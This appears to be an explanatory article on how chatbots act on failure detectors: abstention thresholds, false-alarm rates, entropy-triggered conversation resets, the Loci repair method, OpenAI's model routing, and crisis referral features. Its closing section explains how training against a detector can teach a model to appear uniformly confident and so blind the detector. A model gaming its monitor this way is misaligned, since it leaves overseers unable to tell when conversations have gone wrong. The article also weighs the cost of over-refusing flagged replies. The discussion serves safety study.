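An average error rate of 5% looks acceptable under the rule, even though the average includes 300 answers that each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The penalty for answering those questions is 600 units, compared with 300 for declining them. If a developer sets a target for the average error rate, the system will answer too many questions.

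A model can decline often and still have a high error rate. In Kalai and colleagues' test on obscure facts, Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more often than Gemini 3 Pro but got a larger share of its answers wrong. With a penalty of 20 units per error, both models would have done better by declining every question.

All of this assumes the system has an accurate estimate of the chance of error. Conformal calibration can help set a threshold if new questions resemble those used for calibration, but a model's confidence can become much less accurate once a user argues with it.

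### Most warnings are false

Failures are rare in most ordinary use, so even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a model writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are failures. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable replies:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Acceptable replies | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

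Only 900 of the 50,850 warnings (1.8%) are correct. A flagged reply is about 18 times as likely to be a failure as an average one, but its risk is still below the 5% limit, so the system should send it. Withholding every flagged reply would do 50,850 units of harm and prevent 18,000. It would be justified only if a failure were more than about 56 times as harmful as a refusal.

False warnings are the biggest problem for the failures people fear most, because those failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For at least half of its warnings to be right, a detector that catches 90% of these messages can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 2,200 of the others. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people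 than sick ones.

A second check can make the warnings much more reliable. If another detector with the same error rates examines the 50,850 flagged replies, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will flag 810 of the failures and about 2,500 of the acceptable replies. Nearly a quarter of the remaining warnings are then right, so declining is worthwhile, although the system now misses 190 failures instead of 100. Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes, however. If both respond to long replies, they will tend to raise the same false alarms.

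Looking up a fact is a good second check because it uses evidence from outside the model. If 5% of the names, dates and references in a reply are invented, only about a quarter of the warnings from Obeso and colleagues' probe are right. If the system then checks the flagged details with their web search procedure, nearly two thirds of the remaining warnings will be right, assuming the two methods make unrelated mistakes. The system would also run only about 127 searches per 1,000 details, rather than one for every detail. The figures for the combination are calculated from separate tests of the two methods, not measured in a working chatbot.

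### Starting again from a summary

A web search doesn't help when the model has misunderstood what the user wants. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, treat a sudden rise in uncertainty as a sign that this has happened, and restart the conversation from a summary. Their program computes the token entropy at each step of a reply, using the same formula as semantic entropy but with possible next tokens in place of meanings. It averages this over the reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If the rise is larger than a fixed threshold, it resets the conversation in three steps:

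1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request.
2. A new copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, answers this request.
3. The conversation continues from the new request and answer.

For example, if average entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.55, the increase of 0.25 is enough to reset GPT-4o-mini, whose threshold is 0.2, but not GPT-4o, whose threshold is 0.3. The researchers set each model's threshold by running the model on a separate set of school mathematics problems, then kept that threshold for every task.

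They tested the method on five of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each task. (For GPT-4o with resets, the paper reports an average of 75.6, but its five task scores average 74.1.)

| Model | Everything at once | Over several turns | With resets | User messages per reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 38 |
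| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 29 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 5 |

The gains are larger than those from Laban and colleagues' reminders, but the resets probably don't explain all of them. A task had about six pieces, so GPT-4o reset only about once in every eight or nine conversations. Even if every reset turned a complete failure into a success, GPT-4o's score would rise by about 12 points, but it rose by 23. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are also too large for resets alone to explain. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from the earlier paper instead of running those conversations again, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gains.

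A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence that the timing matters. When the model had to call other software, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a reset every five messages and 4.5 for resets at random, and required fewer resets. But the test used only 50 questions per task, so a difference of 4 points amounts to two questions. In Phi-4, changes in entropy had almost no correlation with changes in the length of replies, which suggests that the signal is not just a measure of length, a problem that has inflated the scores of other detectors.

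Each reset requires the model to write two extra texts, the new request and the new answer. A needless reset can also do harm, since the summary may leave out something important. When the researchers lowered Llama's threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy caused a reset, the results were no better and sometimes worse. The summary also omits the chatbot's replies. If a user has written "let's go with your second suggestion", the rewritten request will refer to a suggestion that is no longer in the conversation.

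A program can reduce this risk by keeping the old conversation. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a method that lets programmers save a conversation, explore an idea in a separate branch, and bring back only the useful messages. In 30 software scenarios with deliberately distracting tangents, branching reduced the context from 31 messages to 13 on average, but improved the quality of replies by only 2.5%. The user decides when to branch, so the method needs no detector. A system that resets automatically could save the conversation in the same way and restore it after a false alarm.

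### Finding the turn that went wrong

A reset rewrites everything the user has said, even though the model may have misunderstood only one message. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a program that tries to find the misunderstood message and repair only the damage from that misunderstanding. Loci starts when the user rejects a proposal, which shows that something is wrong but not what.

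Suppose a user is looking for a hotel, and the assistant has recorded three requirements: cheap, in the east, and with parking. The user rejects the only hotel that meets all three. Loci considers each remaining hotel and asks which requirements would have to be wrong if that hotel were the one the user wanted. If it trusts each record 90%, it multiplies 0.9 for every requirement the hotel meets and 0.1 for every one it doesn't:

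| Hotel | Requirements it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, west, parking | East | 0.081 | 32% |
| Cheap, south, parking | East | 0.081 | 32% |
| Expensive, east, parking | Cheap | 0.081 | 32% |
| Expensive, west, parking | Cheap and east | 0.009 | 4% |

The last column shows each weight divided by the total. (The full method can also account for some misunderstandings being more likely than others.) The chance that a requirement is wrong is the total probability of the hotels that don't meet it. This is 68% for "east", 36% for "cheap", and zero for "parking". The first two add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong at once.

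Loci then compares the most suspicious requirement's score with two thresholds. It deletes the requirement without asking if the score is above the upper threshold, and changes nothing if the score is below the lower one. If the score is in between, it asks the user, for example, "Did you want a hotel in the east?" The question adds one turn to the conversation but prevents the program from deleting a correct requirement.

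The researchers tested Loci in a guessing game like Twenty Questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user. They counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses that the assistant needed after its first wrong guess, averaged over four categories such as animals and food:

| Method | Extra interactions |
|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 41.8 |
| Check the most recent answers first | 20.2 |
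| Loci, always asking | 12.0 |
| Loci, always deleting | 11.1 |
| Loci, choosing between them | 8.1 |

Starting from nothing did badly because it threw away every correct answer along with the mistakes, whereas a reset with a summary tries to keep what the user has said. Starting from nothing did much better on a set of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and similar services, where it needed 3.2 extra interactions compared with 2.6 for Loci. On these dialogues, always deleting the suspicious requirement was even better than choosing case by case, because the assistant could recover a lost requirement with one simple question. Asking before deleting is therefore more useful when the information is harder to replace.

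Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own mistakes. When Morosini and colleagues asked it which of its earlier interpretations were wrong, recovery took far longer than with Loci, which reduced the number of extra interactions by 41% on average. This is a reason to have a separate program diagnose the failure, although a larger model might do better.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, including what they actually want. Such a list exists for hotels but not for advice about a divorce. The method also assumes that the user answers checks correctly and that their wishes don't change. If a user decided halfway through that a hotel in the west would be nicer, Loci would treat the change as a misunderstanding. There are no published results from conversations with real users for either Loci or entropy-guided resetting.

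### Passing the conversation to another model

Since September 2025, OpenAI has used a different response in real conversations, which is to switch models. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when the system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

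By the end of the month, the system was in use with a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm, because the user still gets a reply, though perhaps a slower or more cautious one. But emotional topics are far more common than acute distress, so a broader trigger affects many more people who don't need the switch.

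Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT, but The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the switch isn't obvious otherwise. Some people choose a model because they like its manner, and an unexplained change in the middle of a personal conversation can feel like a rejection. Telling them about every switch might not help, since a user who has just confided something painful would learn that the system had classified it as a risk.

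In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and in conversations about suicide and self-harm. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reduction was about 80%. These estimates come from real use, unlike those for resets and Loci, but they don't show how much the routing helped, because OpenAI had also retrained the model and added other safeguards. It published no comparison of conversations with and without rerouting. It also judged the replies by its own standards, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

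A stricter model may still miss a danger that is visible only in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. The reported results all come from internal tests. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries have little effect on the quality of other conversations. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so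 some contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could make the chatbot needlessly cautious in later conversations.

### Bringing in a person

Some users need help from another person more than a better reply, but chatbots often fail to direct them to it, even after recognising the problem. *DistressBench* (2026) tests models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Besides refusing dangerous requests, a good reply should respond with empathy, calm the situation and direct the user to help available where they live. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises a report by TIME, Scale AI tested 25 advanced models this way. In about 35% of the conversations, the models recognised the user's distress but offered no useful resources such as a crisis line.

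In these cases, a better detector wouldn't help, because the model has already noticed the warning signs. The models also scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%). *DistressBench* doesn't explain the gap, because the clinicians' labels for individual turns weren't reliable enough. The scores come from written test cases, so they don't show how many people in distress would have called a crisis line if the chatbot had suggested it. A representative of Crisis Text Line, an American support service, told TIME that people had contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots, but that it was still unclear how well such referrals work.

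OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes further by alerting somebody the user knows. An adult names a friend or relative in advance, and that person has to accept. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, a warning then passes through several stages:

1. An automated system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
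3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

Human review is slow and expensive, but a false alarm at the last stage could frighten a family and make the user less willing to confide in anyone. Running a second automated check before the human review also keeps the reviewers' work manageable. At five minutes per warning, reviewing all 50,850 warnings in the earlier example would take more than 4,200 hours, while reviewing only those that the second check also flags would take about 280. Still, an hour may be too long to wait in an emergency, which is why ChatGPT also gives users crisis line numbers immediately.

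The feature can help only people who have switched it on. NPR (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, but its reporter had never seen the feature mentioned. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one. She wants research on the feature's effects before she believes it saves lives.

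### Ending the conversation

A system can also stop replying, which prevents further bad replies in that conversation. This might have interrupted some of the delusional exchanges in the Stanford logs, which went on for thousands of messages. But it's a drastic response to a warning that is probably false, and the user can usually open a new chat. If the chatbot keeps no record of the old one, it loses the evidence that something was wrong.

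Ending the conversation is most dangerous for people who are already isolated. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take the silence as proof that nobody wants to listen, and the chatbot can no longer encourage them to call for help. A reminder to take a break, which ChatGPT shows during long sessions, is a milder alternative. Refusing or ending the chat is easier to justify when a user keeps demanding instructions for a crime, because it does little harm compared with the harm it may prevent.

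### Training against the warning

Training a model until its detector stops giving warnings can make the model safer, but it can also make the detector useless. If the developer rewards low-entropy replies, for example, the model may learn to avoid mistakes, or it may learn to be equally confident about everything. Both would reduce the number of resets, but in the second case the system would no longer detect when a conversation had gone wrong. The same can happen with a probe or a second model that judges replies, because training reinforces any reply that gets a good score, whether or not it deserves one.

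Acting on a detector's warnings can make the detector less reliable, even if the model is never trained on them. If a chatbot sends people to a crisis line whenever they mention despair, some who don't want this will learn to use milder words. The detector will then raise fewer warnings, although just as many people are in danger. To notice such changes, a developer needs people to review a random sample of the replies that no detector flagged. The developer should also keep at least one detector out of training as an independent check.
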